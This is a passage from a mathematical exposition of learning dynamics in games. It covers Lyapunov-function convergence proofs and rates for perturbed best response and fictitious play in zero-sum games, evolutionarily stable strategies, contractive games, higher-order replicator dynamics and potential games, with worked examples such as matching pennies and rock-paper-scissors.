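A very small η makes the smoothed best response very steep. For two equally good actions, the softmax probability changes at a rate of 1/(4η) as one payoff rises. Small shocks may also fail to stop cycling, as in Jordan's game. Hussain and colleagues study a related softmax rule, Q-learning, and prove that it converges in any two-player game if each player's η exceeds the largest change that the opponent can cause in the payoff of one of the player's actions. For Shapley's game this means η > 1. The bound η ln 3 is then above 1.09, which is uninformative because no player in that game can gain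 more than 1.

In *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) study a family of learning rules that rest at every Nash equilibrium in which players use all their actions. They show that in some games no rule in the family can make such an equilibrium locally stable. A modified rule that rests at softmax points instead of exact equilibria can make one of those points locally stable in every game with smooth payoffs.

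### Costs that no random shock produces

The converse of the theorem is false. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that with four or more actions, no random shock gives the same choices as the cost V(y) = −Σ ln y_a, which Harsanyi used in 1973.

The proof looks at how two rivals of an action interact. When b's payoff rises, a loses probability at the rate d_ab, the density of ties between a and b at the top. If a third action c also improves, it overtakes some of those ties, so the loss to b slows down. With random shocks, the mixed derivative ∂²C_a/∂π_b∂π_c must therefore be positive. Under the logarithmic cost, it has the same sign as

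y_a + y_b + y_c − (Σ y³ / Σ y²)

where the sums run over all actions. If one action has probability 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the expression for those three is 0.3 − 0.67, which is negative. With only three actions the first part is 1 and the expression is always positive, so the counterexample needs a fourth action to hold most of the probability.

With two actions, the shock and cost models are equally general. Lee and colleagues note that the slope of the cost V is then the quantile function of the difference between the two shocks, so we can find a shock distribution that produces a given cost. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) shows that with more than two actions the cost model is strictly more general.

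Kim and Tewari (2019), in *On the Optimality of Perturbations in Stochastic and Adversarial Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove that the result for the logarithmic cost also holds for the Tsallis entropy, another cost common in machine learning, again for four or more actions.

The Lyapunov arguments use only the cost V, so they also cover choice rules that no random shock can produce. The ordering argument for supermodular games does not extend to all of these rules.

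## Zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, the Nash gap is a Lyapunov function V for the best response dynamic, and it satisfies dV/dt ≤ −cV with c = 1. When payoffs carry random shocks, the regularised gap satisfies the same inequality for the perturbed dynamic. In both cases the convergence proof also gives an explicit rate, since the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

### The gap shrinks at a rate equal to its size

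Let A be the matrix of payoffs to the row player, x the row player's mixed strategy and y the column player's. The row player expects x·Ay and the column player −x·Ay. Let H(y) be the most the row player can earn against y, and K(x) the least the row player can end up with when using x:

H(y) = maxₐ (Ay)ₐ and K(x) = min_b (xA)_b

The row player could gain H(y) − x·Ay by switching, and the column player could gain x·Ay − K(x). When we add the two, x·Ay cancels, so the Nash gap, written v in this section, is

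v = H(y) − K(x)

Let r be the row player's best response to y, and c the column player's best response to x. Then H(y) = r·Ay and K(x) = x·Ac, and the best response dynamic is dx/ds = r − x and dy/ds = c − y.

As y moves, H(y) can change because r earns a different payoff against the new y, and also because the row player may switch to a better r. Only the first effect enters the derivative. To see why, compare H at two nearby times s and s′. The strategy r(s) is still available at time s′, so

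H(y(s′)) − H(y(s)) ≥ r(s)·A(y(s′) − y(s))

Divide both sides by s′ − s. If s′ is later than s, this gives a lower bound on the slope of H. If s′ is earlier, we divide by a negative number and get an upper bound, which approaches the same value as s′ approaches s. Wherever H has a derivative along the path, which is at almost every time, that derivative must equal r·A(dy/ds). Economists call this an envelope argument. It gives

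dH/ds = r·A(c − y) = r·Ac − H(y)

and in the same way

dK/ds = (r − x)·Ac = r·Ac − K(x)

The payoff r·Ac, which the row player earns while both players use their current best responses, appears in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

dv/ds = −v

Hence v(s) = e^(−s) v(0), which is a decay of 1/t in rounds.

Brown argued for this kind of convergence around 1950, though *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games* describes his arguments as heuristic. Hofbauer gave a Lyapunov proof in a 1995 preprint. *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play* (Harris, 1998) gives the standard formal proof, with the 1/t rate.

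The rate does not depend on the number of actions. If all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the gap is at most 2, so a path that starts at round 1 has a gap of at most 0.01 by round 200. The equality also means that the gap never falls faster than 1/t. Even after players find the right strategy, their averages still include their old mistakes, whose weight shrinks only as new rounds are added.

### Matching pennies

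Let p be the matcher's average probability of heads and q the opponent's, and set a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1. Both numbers run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and the equilibrium is a = b = 0. The matcher expects ab. Always showing heads would earn b and always showing tails −b, so the matcher's best payoff is |b|. The opponent expects −ab and can get |a|. The Nash gap is therefore

v = (|b| − ab) + (|a| + ab) = |a| + |b|

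The matcher best-responds with the sign of b, and the opponent with the opposite of the sign of a:

da/ds = sign(b) − a and db/ds = −sign(a) − b

So |a| changes at the rate sign(a)·sign(b) − |a|, and |b| at the rate −sign(a)·sign(b) − |b|. The products cancel in the sum, so dv/ds = −(|a| + |b|).

Suppose that after 50 rounds the matcher has shown heads 30 times and the opponent 35 times. Then a = 0.2, b = 0.4 and the gap is 0.60, as in the earlier example. If play then follows the continuous path, it develops as follows.

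| Round | a | b | Nash gap | What the players do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | Matcher shows heads, opponent tails |
| 70 | 0.429 | 0 | 0.429 | Matcher switches to tails |
| 100 | 0 | −0.300 | 0.300 | Opponent switches to heads |
| 130 | −0.231 | 0 | 0.231 | Matcher switches to heads |
| 160 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 | Opponent switches to tails |

The sum |a| + |b| always decreases, but neither term falls steadily. Between rounds 50 and 70, for instance, a more than doubles while b drops to zero. The gap multiplied by the number of rounds is 30 in every row of the table, and from round 70 on, one of the players switches every 30 rounds.

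### A proof of the minimax theorem

*Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero–Sum Games* (Hofbauer and Sorin, 2006) extends the result to games with infinitely many strategies. Each player chooses a point in a compact convex set, and the payoff U(x, y) to the row player is continuous, concave in x and convex in y. In a finite game U is x·Ay, which is linear in each player's strategy.

The proof changes in one place. A convex function lies above its tangents, so as y moves towards c, U(r, y) changes at a rate of at most U(r, c) − U(r, y). This gives dH/ds ≤ U(r, c) − H. Concavity in x gives dK/ds ≥ U(r, c) − K, and together they yield

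dv/ds ≤ −v

The equality for finite games thus becomes an inequality, and the gap may fall faster than 1/t but not more slowly.

Their theorem also implies that these games have a value, without assuming it. For all x and y, H(y) ≥ U(x, y) ≥ K(x), so the minimum of H is at least the maximum of K, and the difference between them is the smallest possible v. Since v tends to zero along every path, this difference is zero. The minimum of H therefore equals the maximum of K, which is the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved for finite games in 1928. Their common value w is the value of the game. Because H(y) ≥ w, it follows that K(x) ≥ w − v, so the row player's average strategy guarantees at least the value of the game minus the current gap v, whatever the opponent does.

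The players' average payoffs also converge. With time measured in rounds, the equation for H in a finite game is d(tH)/dt = r·Ac, so the row player's total earnings over any period equal the change in t·H(y). Dividing by t shows that the average payoff approaches H(y), which tends to w. In the table, the matcher loses 20, wins 30, loses 30 and wins 30, for a total of 10, which equals the rise in t·|b| from 20 to 30.

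If the game has many equilibria, the theorem shows only that the path approaches the set of equilibria. Hofbauer and Sorin note that in finite games the distance to this set also falls like 1/t.

### The regularised gap under payoff shocks

When both players' payoffs carry random shocks, represented by the costs V₁ and V₂, the dynamics are dx/ds = B₁ − x and dy/ds = B₂ − y, where B₁ is the row player's smoothed best response to y and B₂ is the column player's to x. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove convergence using the regularised gap Gη, and Hofbauer and Sandholm use the same function for stochastic fictitious play.

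The row player's share of Gη is

W₁(Ay) − x·Ay + V₁(x)

Its derivative has two parts, one from the row player's own movement and one from the opponent's. Because the gradient of W₁ at Ay is B₁, the derivative is

−(Ay − ∇V₁(x))·(B₁ − x) + (B₁ − x)·A(B₂ − y)

The first part is minus the quantity in the key lemma, so it is negative unless x = B₁. The second part is the cross term. It measures how the opponent's movement changes what the row player could gain by moving from x to B₁, and it can have either sign. In a general game this is where the argument fails. In a zero-sum game the column player's payoffs are −x·Ay, so the column player's share has the cross term

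−(B₁ − x)·A(B₂ − y)

and the two cancel. Hofbauer and Hopkins conclude that Gη falls except at a rest point. The Bregman divergences also tell us how fast. The quantity in the lemma equals D(B₁, x) + D(x, B₁) for the row player, and D(x, B₁) is exactly the row player's share of Gη. Adding the column player's terms gives

dGη/ds = −Gη − D(B₁, x) − D(B₂, y) ≤ −Gη

The regularised gap therefore satisfies Gη(s) ≤ e^(−s) Gη(0), so it falls at least as fast as 1/t. In matching pennies with softmax choice, Gη is 0.473 and falls at a rate of 0.634 when η = 0.1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.4.

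The inequality also follows from Hofbauer and Sorin's result if the costs V₁ and V₂ are continuous on all mixed strategies, as the softmax cost is. Their result then applies to the modified game because its payoff, x·Ay − V₁(x) + V₂(y), is concave in x and convex in y. The best response dynamic of the modified game is the perturbed best response dynamic of the original game.

The bound on the rate does not depend on η. Combining it with the earlier bound on the Nash gap gives

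Nash gap ≤ e^(−s) Gη(0) + η Σᵢ ln nᵢ

For the differential equation, we can therefore make the second term as small as we like without slowing the decay of the first.

### Distance to the rest point

When the payoffs sum to zero, the terms x·Ay cancel from the regularised gap as they did from the Nash gap:

Gη = W₁(Ay) + W₂(−xA) + V₁(x) + V₂(y)

The first two terms are convex and the costs are strictly convex, so Gη has only one minimum, which is the only rest point even if the original game has many Nash equilibria. For example, in a game where every action always has the same payoff, every profile is a Nash equilibrium, but the rest point is the profile with the lowest cost. With softmax choice, Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, write Gη as η times the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences,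 which measure how much each player's strategy differs from the smoothed best response.

To turn a bound on Gη into a bound on distance, we need the costs to be strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The softmax cost η Σ xₐ ln xₐ has second derivative η/xₐ in each probability, which is at least η. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, use this to show that

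Gη ≥ (η/2) × (squared distance to the rest point)

The distance is therefore at most √(2Gη/η), which falls at least as fast as e^(−s/2), or 1/√t.

This bound can be very loose when η is small. In the matching pennies example, the distance starts at 0.32. After 100 times as many rounds, Gη is at most 0.0047 and the distance is below 0.03, but the bound guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.31.

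Near the rest point, Gη falls faster than the global inequality guarantees. Hofbauer and Hopkins linearise the dynamic there and find that every eigenvalue has real part −1. The distance to the rest point therefore shrinks like e^(−s), or 1/t, at every noise level, while the imaginary parts make the path spiral. In matching pennies with softmax choice, the eigenvalues are −1 ± i/η. With η = 0.1, one turn of the spiral takes 0.63 units of s, during which the number of rounds played grows by a factor of about 1.9. Since Gη is close to a multiple of the squared distance near the rest point, it falls like 1/t², whereas the global inequality guarantees only 1/t.

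### Games that are zero-sum after rescaling

Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on what the opponent does, does not change that player's best responses. Hofbauer and Hopkins call a game a rescaled zero-sum game if such changes make it zero-sum. This class includes every two-player, two-action game whose only equilibrium is mixed.

Their proof covers these games with one adjustment, multiplying the column player's share of Gη by a constant that makes the cross terms cancel again. The weighted sum satisfies the same decay inequality, so the rate is still 1/t.

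Hofbauer and Hopkins also prove a converse. Suppose a game has an isolated equilibrium that uses every action, and for every admissible pair of costs the corresponding rest point stays locally stable however small the shocks become. Then the game must be a rescaled zero-sum game. In any other game with such an equilibrium, some costs make the rest point unstable, though the equilibrium may still be stable for other costs, as happens in some games with three actions per player. The proof allows any admissible costs, including ones that no random shock produces. They conjecture that the result still holds if only costs produced by random shocks are allowed, but could not prove it.

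### Networks of two-person games

The argument also works with more than two players. *Fictitious Play in Networks* (Ewerhart and Valkanova, 2019) studies games in which each player plays a two-person game with each neighbour in a network and receives the sum of the payoffs. A player's choices in these games may depend on each other. For example, a defender with a limited number of guards must divide them among several attackers. Ewerhart and Valkanova assume only that all players' payoffs sum to zero, so both players in a pair may gain as long as others lose the same amount.

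Let xᵢ be player i's average strategy, mᵢ the current best response, and Aᵢⱼ the matrix of i's payoffs against neighbour j. Payoffs at x sum to zero, so the Nash gap is the sum of what the best responses earn:

v = Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢ·Aᵢⱼxⱼ

By the envelope argument, v changes at the rate

Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢ·Aᵢⱼ(mⱼ − xⱼ)

The terms with mⱼ add up to the total payoff when everyone plays a current best response, which is zero, and the remaining terms add up to −v. The Nash gap is therefore exactly proportional to 1/t for a network of any size.

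However, the gap is a sum over all players, so it may start high in a large network. If each of 100 players could gain 0.5 at the start, the gap is 50. To guarantee that no player can gain more than 0.01, the players need 5,000 times as many rounds as they had already played.

Ewerhart and Valkanova prove this for play without shocks and leave the case of stochastic fictitious play as a conjecture. For the differential equation, the calculation with the regularised gap carries over. The cross terms are now

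Σᵢ Σⱼ (Bᵢ − xᵢ)·Aᵢⱼ(Bⱼ − xⱼ)

and they sum to zero because the total payoff is zero at every mixed profile. So dGη/ds ≤ −Gη holds in these networks too.

Rescaling is harder in a network, because each player's payoffs must be rescaled by the same factor in all their games. Ewerhart and Valkanova show this with pairs of players who compete for a prize at some cost. If both rivals value the prize equally, we can add each one's cost to the other's payoff. This makes the pair's payoffs add up to a constant, and it leaves best responses unchanged because players can't influence the amount added to their own payoff. If their valuations differ, one rival's payoffs need rescaling first. In a network without loops, we can do this player by player, working outwards from any starting point.

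Convergence can fail when three players are linked in a triangle. In an example by Ewerhart and Valkanova, each player chooses low or high effort, and values winning against one neighbour at 6 and against the other at 3. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses low effort. Yet the players' average probabilities of high effort can cycle forever through (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7). Each leg of the cycle doubles the total number of rounds played, so a full cycle multiplies it by eight.

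With three or more players, payoffs that sum to zero do not guarantee convergence unless the game also has the network structure. Ewerhart and Valkanova take a two-player game of Shapley's type, in which fictitious play cycles, and add a third player who has a single action and pays whatever the other two win. The three payoffs sum to zero, but the third player makes no decisions, so the first two still cycle. The third player's payoff depends on the combination of the other two players' actions, so the game is not a network of two-person games.

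The calculation shows where such games escape the proof. If player 1's payoff depends on the combination of actions of players 2 and 3, the most that player 1 can earn changes at the rate

u₁(m₁, m₂, x₃) + u₁(m₁, x₂, m₃) − 2u₁(m₁, x₂, x₃)

The first two terms mix one opponent's current action with the other's average. When we add the corresponding terms for players 2 and 3, each belongs to a different profile, so the zero-sum property does not make them cancel.

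### Continuous time and actual rounds

These rates hold for the differential equations, in which players can change their actions at any instant. If the matching pennies path starts at round 1 instead of round 50, with the same gap of 0.6, one of the players soon has to switch every 0.6 rounds, which is impossible when players move once per round. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that discrete fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game, but it can be much slower than the continuous version. In a simulation in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), the gap after t rounds is about 0.36 t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

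## Games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy

In zero-sum games, the two players' cross terms cancel. Games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy have only one cross term, which is never positive and so speeds up the decay. These games come from evolutionary biology, where members of one large population meet at random in pairs and play a symmetric game.

Let A be the payoff matrix, where Aᵢⱼ is the payoff to action i against action j. The state x gives the share of the population using each action. Action i then earns (Ax)ᵢ on average, and the population's average payoff is x·Ax. In the one-population version of stochastic fictitious play, two members of a group play in each round, and x is the average of all past choices. The mean dynamic is again dx/ds = B − x, where B is now the smoothed best response to x itself.

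John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionarily stable strategies in 1973. A strategy x* is evolutionarily stable if

x*·Ax > x·Ax for every x ≠ x* close to x*

Suppose a few newcomers with another strategy enter a population that plays x*, shifting the overall mixture to x. The inequality means that x* then earns more than the newcomers. The strategy x* is interior if it uses every action.

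In rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of b for a win, −c for a loss and 0 for a tie, the natural candidate is x* = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A short calculation gives

x*·Ax − x·Ax = ((b − c)/2) |x − x*|²

where |x − x*| is the ordinary distance. The even mixture is therefore evolutionarily stable exactly when a win pays more than a loss costs.

### What stability implies about the payoffs

At an interior equilibrium all actions earn the same, so (x* − x)·Ax* = 0 for every x. Evolutionary stability says that (x* − x)·Ax > 0 for x near x*. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

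(x* − x)·A(x* − x) < 0

A feasible change of strategy is a vector z whose entries add up to zero, because any share that one action gains must come from the others. Every such z is a multiple of x* − x for some x near x*, so

z·Az < 0 for every feasible z ≠ 0

This property, called negative definiteness, concerns the whole matrix, so a condition on states near x* also has consequences for states far from it. In particular, x* is the only Nash equilibrium.

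The argument works only for a single population. Suppose buyers meet only sellers, and both groups are at an equilibrium that uses every action. Buyers who change strategy earn as much as before, because all buyer actions do equally well against the sellers and buyers never meet each other. The strict inequality that evolutionary stability requires therefore fails, so no interior evolutionarily stable strategy can exist. Reinhard Selten made this point in 1980.

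Hofbauer and Sandholm's 2009 paper on stable games shows that even the weaker condition z·Az ≤ 0 is restrictive with two populations. The corresponding expression is then a sum of products of one buyer change and one seller change, so reversing the buyers' change flips its sign. If the expression is never positive, it must therefore always be zero, as in a zero-sum game.

### The gap falls at least as fast as 1/t

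Hofbauer found a Lyapunov function for the perturbed dynamic in 2000, and Hofbauer and Sandholm used it for stochastic fictitious play two years later. With the sign reversed, it is

G(x) = W(Ax) − x·Ax + V(x)

This is one player's share of the regularised gap. Both players in a match face the same population, so counting one is enough.

To differentiate G along a solution, use the fact that the gradient of W at Ax is B. The three parts of G contribute

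B·A(dx/ds) − x·A(dx/ds) − (Ax − ∇V(x))·(dx/ds)

Since dx/ds = B − x, the first two terms combine into (dx/ds)·A(dx/ds), and the third is the expression in the key lemma. Its two Bregman divergences are D(x, B), which equals G, and D(B, x). Therefore

dG/ds = −G − D(B, x) + (dx/ds)·A(dx/ds) ≤ −G

The last term is never positive, because dx/ds is a feasible change of strategy. Hence G(s) ≤ e^(−s) G(0), so the bound decays as 1/t in the number of rounds t, as it does in zero-sum games.

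In rock-paper-scissors with b = 2 and c = 1, at the state x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), paper earns 0.8, rock and scissors each earn 0.1, and the population average is 0.31. Under softmax choice with η = 0.5, G is 0.176 and falls at a rate of 0.462, and the new term accounts for 0.125 of that rate.

The new term also improves the bound on distance. In zero-sum games only the costs make the gap curve upwards, so the bound weakens as η shrinks. Here −x·Ax curves upwards as well, and in rock-paper-scissors

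G ≥ ½(η + b − c) |x − x*|²

The bound therefore remains useful for arbitrarily small shocks.

Near the centre, the dynamic has eigenvalues with real part −1 − (b − c)/(6η). With b = 2, c = 1 and η = 0.1, this is −2.7, so the distance to the centre falls like t^(−2.7) instead of the guaranteed t^(−1/2). The centre can become unstable when the loss from losing is larger than the gain from winning. With b = 1 and c = 2, this happens once η is below 1/6.

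Without shocks, the best response dynamic reaches the centre in finite time. While paper is the best response, the population moves towards paper, and because a tie pays nothing, paper's payoff decays like e^(−s). The same holds for the other two actions, so the highest payoff always decays at this rate. It cannot fall below the average of the three payoffs, which is always (b − c)/3. When it reaches that value, all three payoffs are equal and the population is at the centre. From x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the highest payoff must fall from 0.8 to 1/3, which multiplies the number of rounds by 2.4, so a path that starts at round 50 reaches the centre at round 120.

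The state reaches any interior evolutionarily stable strategy in finite time. Away from equilibrium, some action is not a best response, so the state moves towards a point on the boundary. Near x*, its speed and the extra decay from the new term therefore both stay above fixed positive numbers. In rock-paper-scissors, real play cannot follow the last part of the path because that part contains infinitely many switches.

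### The replicator dynamic and relative entropy

The replicator dynamic, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, describes a population in which successful actions spread in proportion to how common they already are:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]

Here t is ordinary time, not a count of rounds in fictitious play. The gap G is not the right Lyapunov function for this equation. The standard choice is the relative entropy of x* with respect to x:

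H(x) = Σᵢ x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ)

It is zero at x* and grows without limit as any action that x* uses disappears. Its derivative is −Σᵢ x*ᵢ (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ, and the shares xᵢ cancel:

dH/dt = −(x* − x)·Ax = (x* − x)·A(x* − x)

The last step uses the equal payoffs at x*. For rock-paper-scissors this becomes

dH/dt = −((b − c)/2) |x − x*|²

Close to the centre, H is approximately (3/2)|x − x*|², so H decays like e^(−(b−c)t/3) and the distance to the centre decays like e^(−(b−c)t/6). With b = 2 and c = 1, the distance halves about every 4.2 units of time. With b = 1.01 and c = 1, the centre is still evolutionarily stable, but the distance takes about 416 units to halve.

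This exponential rate does not hold from every starting point. The squared distance to the centre is at most 2/3, so H falls at a rate of at most (b − c)/3. If b = 2, c = 1, and paper and scissors each start with a share of one in a million, H starts at 8.1 and takes at least 24 units of time to reach 0.1. This time grows without limit as the starting shares of paper and scissors shrink.

When b = c, the entropy stays constant and the population circles the centre on closed curves. When b < c, the entropy grows and the population spirals outwards. The perturbed best response dynamic, by contrast, satisfies dG/ds ≤ −G even when b = c.

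*Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that relative entropy is also a Lyapunov function near an evolutionarily stable state when the replicator dynamic runs in discrete steps. The paper derives this function from the dynamic's geometry, and the same reasoning gives squared Euclidean distance for the related projection dynamic.

### Contractive games

Hofbauer and Sandholm's 2009 paper extends negative definiteness to games in which payoffs need not be linear in the state. Let F(x) list the payoffs of all actions at x. The game is stable, or contractive in more recent work, if

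(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y

A contractive game is strictly contractive if equality in the defining inequality holds only for y = x. In any contractive game, when a small group switches from action i to action j, the payoff of j cannot improve relative to that of i. Games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy are strictly contractive, while zero-sum games satisfy the inequality with equality for all x and y.

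*Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) gives a traffic example that does not need pairwise matching. Drivers choose between three routes, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of drivers on each. The travel times are 3x₁ + x₃, 2x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃, so each route slows down as drivers join it. The only equilibrium is (4/11, 6/11, 1/11), where every route takes 13/11.

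The Nash equilibria of a contractive game form a convex set. Moving from any state in the direction of the payoff vector never increases the distance to an equilibrium. This does not ensure convergence, because learning rules seldom move exactly in that direction.

### Why the revision rule must be integrable

In a population model, people occasionally reconsider their action. Let τⱼ be the rate at which they switch to action j, and suppose that it depends only on the excess payoffs, which are the differences between each action's payoff and the population average. The state then follows

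dx/dt = τ − λx, where λ = Σⱼ τⱼ

An acute angle between the direction of motion and the payoff vector is not enough to guarantee convergence here. Hofbauer and Sandholm show this with rock-paper-scissors where b = c = 1. In their rule, people switch to an action in proportion to its positive excess payoff, but they almost stop switching to it when the action it beats is also doing well. The angle is always acute away from equilibrium, yet from many starting points the population ends up in a permanent cycle.

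The missing condition is integrability, which requires τ to be the gradient of some function of the excess payoffs. It holds for any rule in which τⱼ depends only on action j's own excess payoff. It also holds for softmax choice, because the softmax probabilities are the gradient of W.

In this game the payoff vector at x is perpendicular to the line from x to the centre. An acute angle therefore makes the population circulate, but it can drift inwards or outwards as it goes. Consider the circle of radius r around the centre. As x moves round it, the payoff vector also traces a circle, and its direction of change always points along the line between x and the centre. The integral of a gradient around a closed loop is zero, so the average of τ·(x − x*) over the circle is zero too. That leaves

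average rate of change of r²/2 = −r² × (average of λ)

Thus the drift, averaged over the circle, is inward. This is not an average along an actual path, so the calculation shows the role of integrability but does not prove convergence. The proof uses a Lyapunov function built from the function whose gradient is τ.

Some rules compare each alternative's payoff with that of the person's current action instead of the average payoff. For these rules, Hofbauer and Sandholm replace integrability with impartiality, which means that the rate of switching to action j may depend on the current action only through the payoff difference.

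### What the proofs say about speed

The table lists a Lyapunov function L for each of six dynamics in contractive games. Here n is the number of actions, eⱼ is the excess payoff of action j, and [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The constant μ ≥ 0 measures how strongly the game contracts, meaning that (y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ −μ|y − x|². In rock-paper-scissors, μ = (b − c)/2.

| Dynamic | Lyapunov function L | Decay |
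|---|---|---|
| Best response | maxⱼ eⱼ | dL/dt ≤ −L |
| Logit (softmax) | regularised gap | dL/dt ≤ −L |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | ½ Σⱼ [eⱼ]₊² | dL/dt ≤ −(2L)^(3/2) |
| Smith | ½ Σᵢⱼ xᵢ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊² | dL/dt ≤ −(2L)^(3/2)/(2√n) |
| Replicator | relative entropy from x* | dL/dt ≤ −μ\|x − x*\|² |
| Projection | \|x − x*\|² | dL/dt ≤ −2μL |

Hofbauer and Sandholm state the inequality for the best response dynamic. For the next three, their theorems establish only that L falls, but the rates shown follow from expressions in the proofs. In the Smith dynamic, people switch to actions with higher payoffs at a rate equal to the payoff difference. L then falls at a rate of at least half the sum of xᵢ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊³, and an inequality between averages of squares and cubes shows that this sum is at least a constant times L^(3/2). L therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t², and the Nash gap at least as fast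 as 1/t, in ordinary time.

The first four rates do not depend on μ, so they still hold in games that only just satisfy the contractive condition. The rates for the replicator and projection dynamics disappear at μ = 0, where both dynamics can cycle.

*Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma, 2025) studies the same dynamics through regret, the total payoff the best fixed strategy would have received minus the learner's total payoff. Under the replicator and projection dynamics, regret stays below a constant for every stream of payoffs. The other four have no such guarantee. When one action's payoff is sin t and the other's is always 0.5, the average payoff is 0.36 under the logit dynamic and 0.453 under the Smith dynamic, both below the 0.5 from always choosing the constant action.

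By their theorem, bounded regret implies convergence in every strictly contractive game, but the theorem gives no rate. If μ > 0, a weak rate follows. Regret against x* is at least μ times the integral of |x − x*|², so if the regret never exceeds R, the smallest squared distance up to time t is at most R/(μt). For the replicator dynamic, R is the initial value of H.

Some convergence results also cover games with infinitely many actions. *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023) proves convergence for the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic and for impartial comparison rules, in the weak sense that averages of continuous functions over the population converge. *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets* (Perkins and Leslie, 2014) proves that a process similar to stochastic fictitious play converges in one-population games with negative definite payoffs. These results,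 too, do not give a convergence rate.

### Higher-order replicator dynamics

The replicator dynamic can also describe a learner who scores each action by its total payoff so far and uses softmax to turn the scores into choice probabilities. A higher-order version adds a filtered record of the same payoffs to each score. For example, the filter might be the sum of two running averages that discount old payoffs at different rates, which gives recent payoffs extra weight.

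In 2026 Abdelraouf and colleagues proved that an isolated interior equilibrium of any contractive game is locally stable if the filter is strictly passive. A filter is strictly passive if, when payoffs oscillate at any frequency, its output is less than a quarter of a cycle out of step with them. The theorem covers rock-paper-scissors with b = c = 1, where the ordinary replicator dynamic cycles. With the two running averages, whose weights decay at rates 1 and 2, linearising at the centre shows that the distance to equilibrium shrinks like e^(−0.37t).

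The general proof gives no convergence rate. It bounds the derivative of its Lyapunov function only in terms of the filter's internal state, so the derivative may reach zero before the strategies reach equilibrium. The proof therefore needs LaSalle's principle to establish convergence.

The global convergence theorem covers only strictly contractive games with a symmetric payoff matrix, which are also potential games. One version of the theorem gives an exponential rate, without an explicit constant. The example for that version is a learner whose scores entirely lose the effect of old payoffs. In the traffic game, this learner converges exponentially to about (0.33, 0.41, 0.26). This is a softmax rest point, not the Nash equilibrium, which puts only 0.09 on the third route.

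In their paper on stabilization limits, Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that any filter that is not passive makes the interior equilibrium of some strictly contractive game unstable, for any number of actions from three upwards. Their example filter feeds one running average into another, and its output lags by more than a quarter of a cycle when payoffs oscillate quickly. The example game is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 2.89 and a loss scores −2.44. Small deviations from the centre shrink like e^(−0.075t) under the ordinary replicator dynamic, but some of them grow like e^(0.05t) with the filter.

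## Potential games

In zero-sum games and games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, the Nash gap, or its regularised version, falls at a rate at least equal to its size. A Lyapunov function is easier to find in potential games, but there the Nash gap only equals the speed at which that function rises. Convergence is therefore easy to prove but can take an extremely large number of rounds.

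### One function for everyone's incentives

A potential game has a function Φ of the players' actions, the potential. Whenever one player switches while the others stay put, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Suppose two drivers each choose road A or road B. Road A takes 10 minutes if one driver takes it and 20 minutes if both do. Road B always takes 15 minutes. Each driver's payoff is minus their travel time.

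| Roads chosen | Payoff to driver 1 | Payoff to driver 2 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | −20 | −20 | −30 |
| A, B | −10 | −15 | −25 |
| B, A | −15 | −10 | −25 |
| B, B | −15 | −15 | −30 |

If driver 1 leaves road A, which driver 2 also uses, driver 1's trip becomes 5 minutes shorter and Φ rises by 5. The switch also shortens driver 2's trip by 10 minutes, but Φ changes only by the gain of the player who switches.

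Best responses depend only on payoff differences, so they stay the same if we replace every player's payoff with Φ. We can therefore treat any potential game as one in which all players receive the same payoff. The action combination with the largest Φ is always a Nash equilibrium, because no player can raise Φ by changing only their own action.

### The Nash gap as a speed

Let Φ(x) be the expected potential when the players randomise according to x. It is linear in each player's own strategy. Under the best response dynamic, player i moves with velocity mᵢ − xᵢ towards a current best response mᵢ, which changes Φ at the rate Φ(mᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Φ(x). That is exactly what player i could gain by switching to mᵢ. Adding up the players gives

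dΦ/ds = Σᵢ [uᵢ(mᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)] = G(x)

So the potential rises at a rate equal to the Nash gap, and it stops rising only at a Nash equilibrium.

With payoff shocks, the Lyapunov function is the potential minus the players' costs:

Π(x) = Φ(x) − Σᵢ Vᵢ(xᵢ)

Its gradient with respect to xᵢ is Uᵢ − ∇Vᵢ(xᵢ), where Uᵢ lists the payoffs of player i's actions. Along the perturbed best response dynamic,

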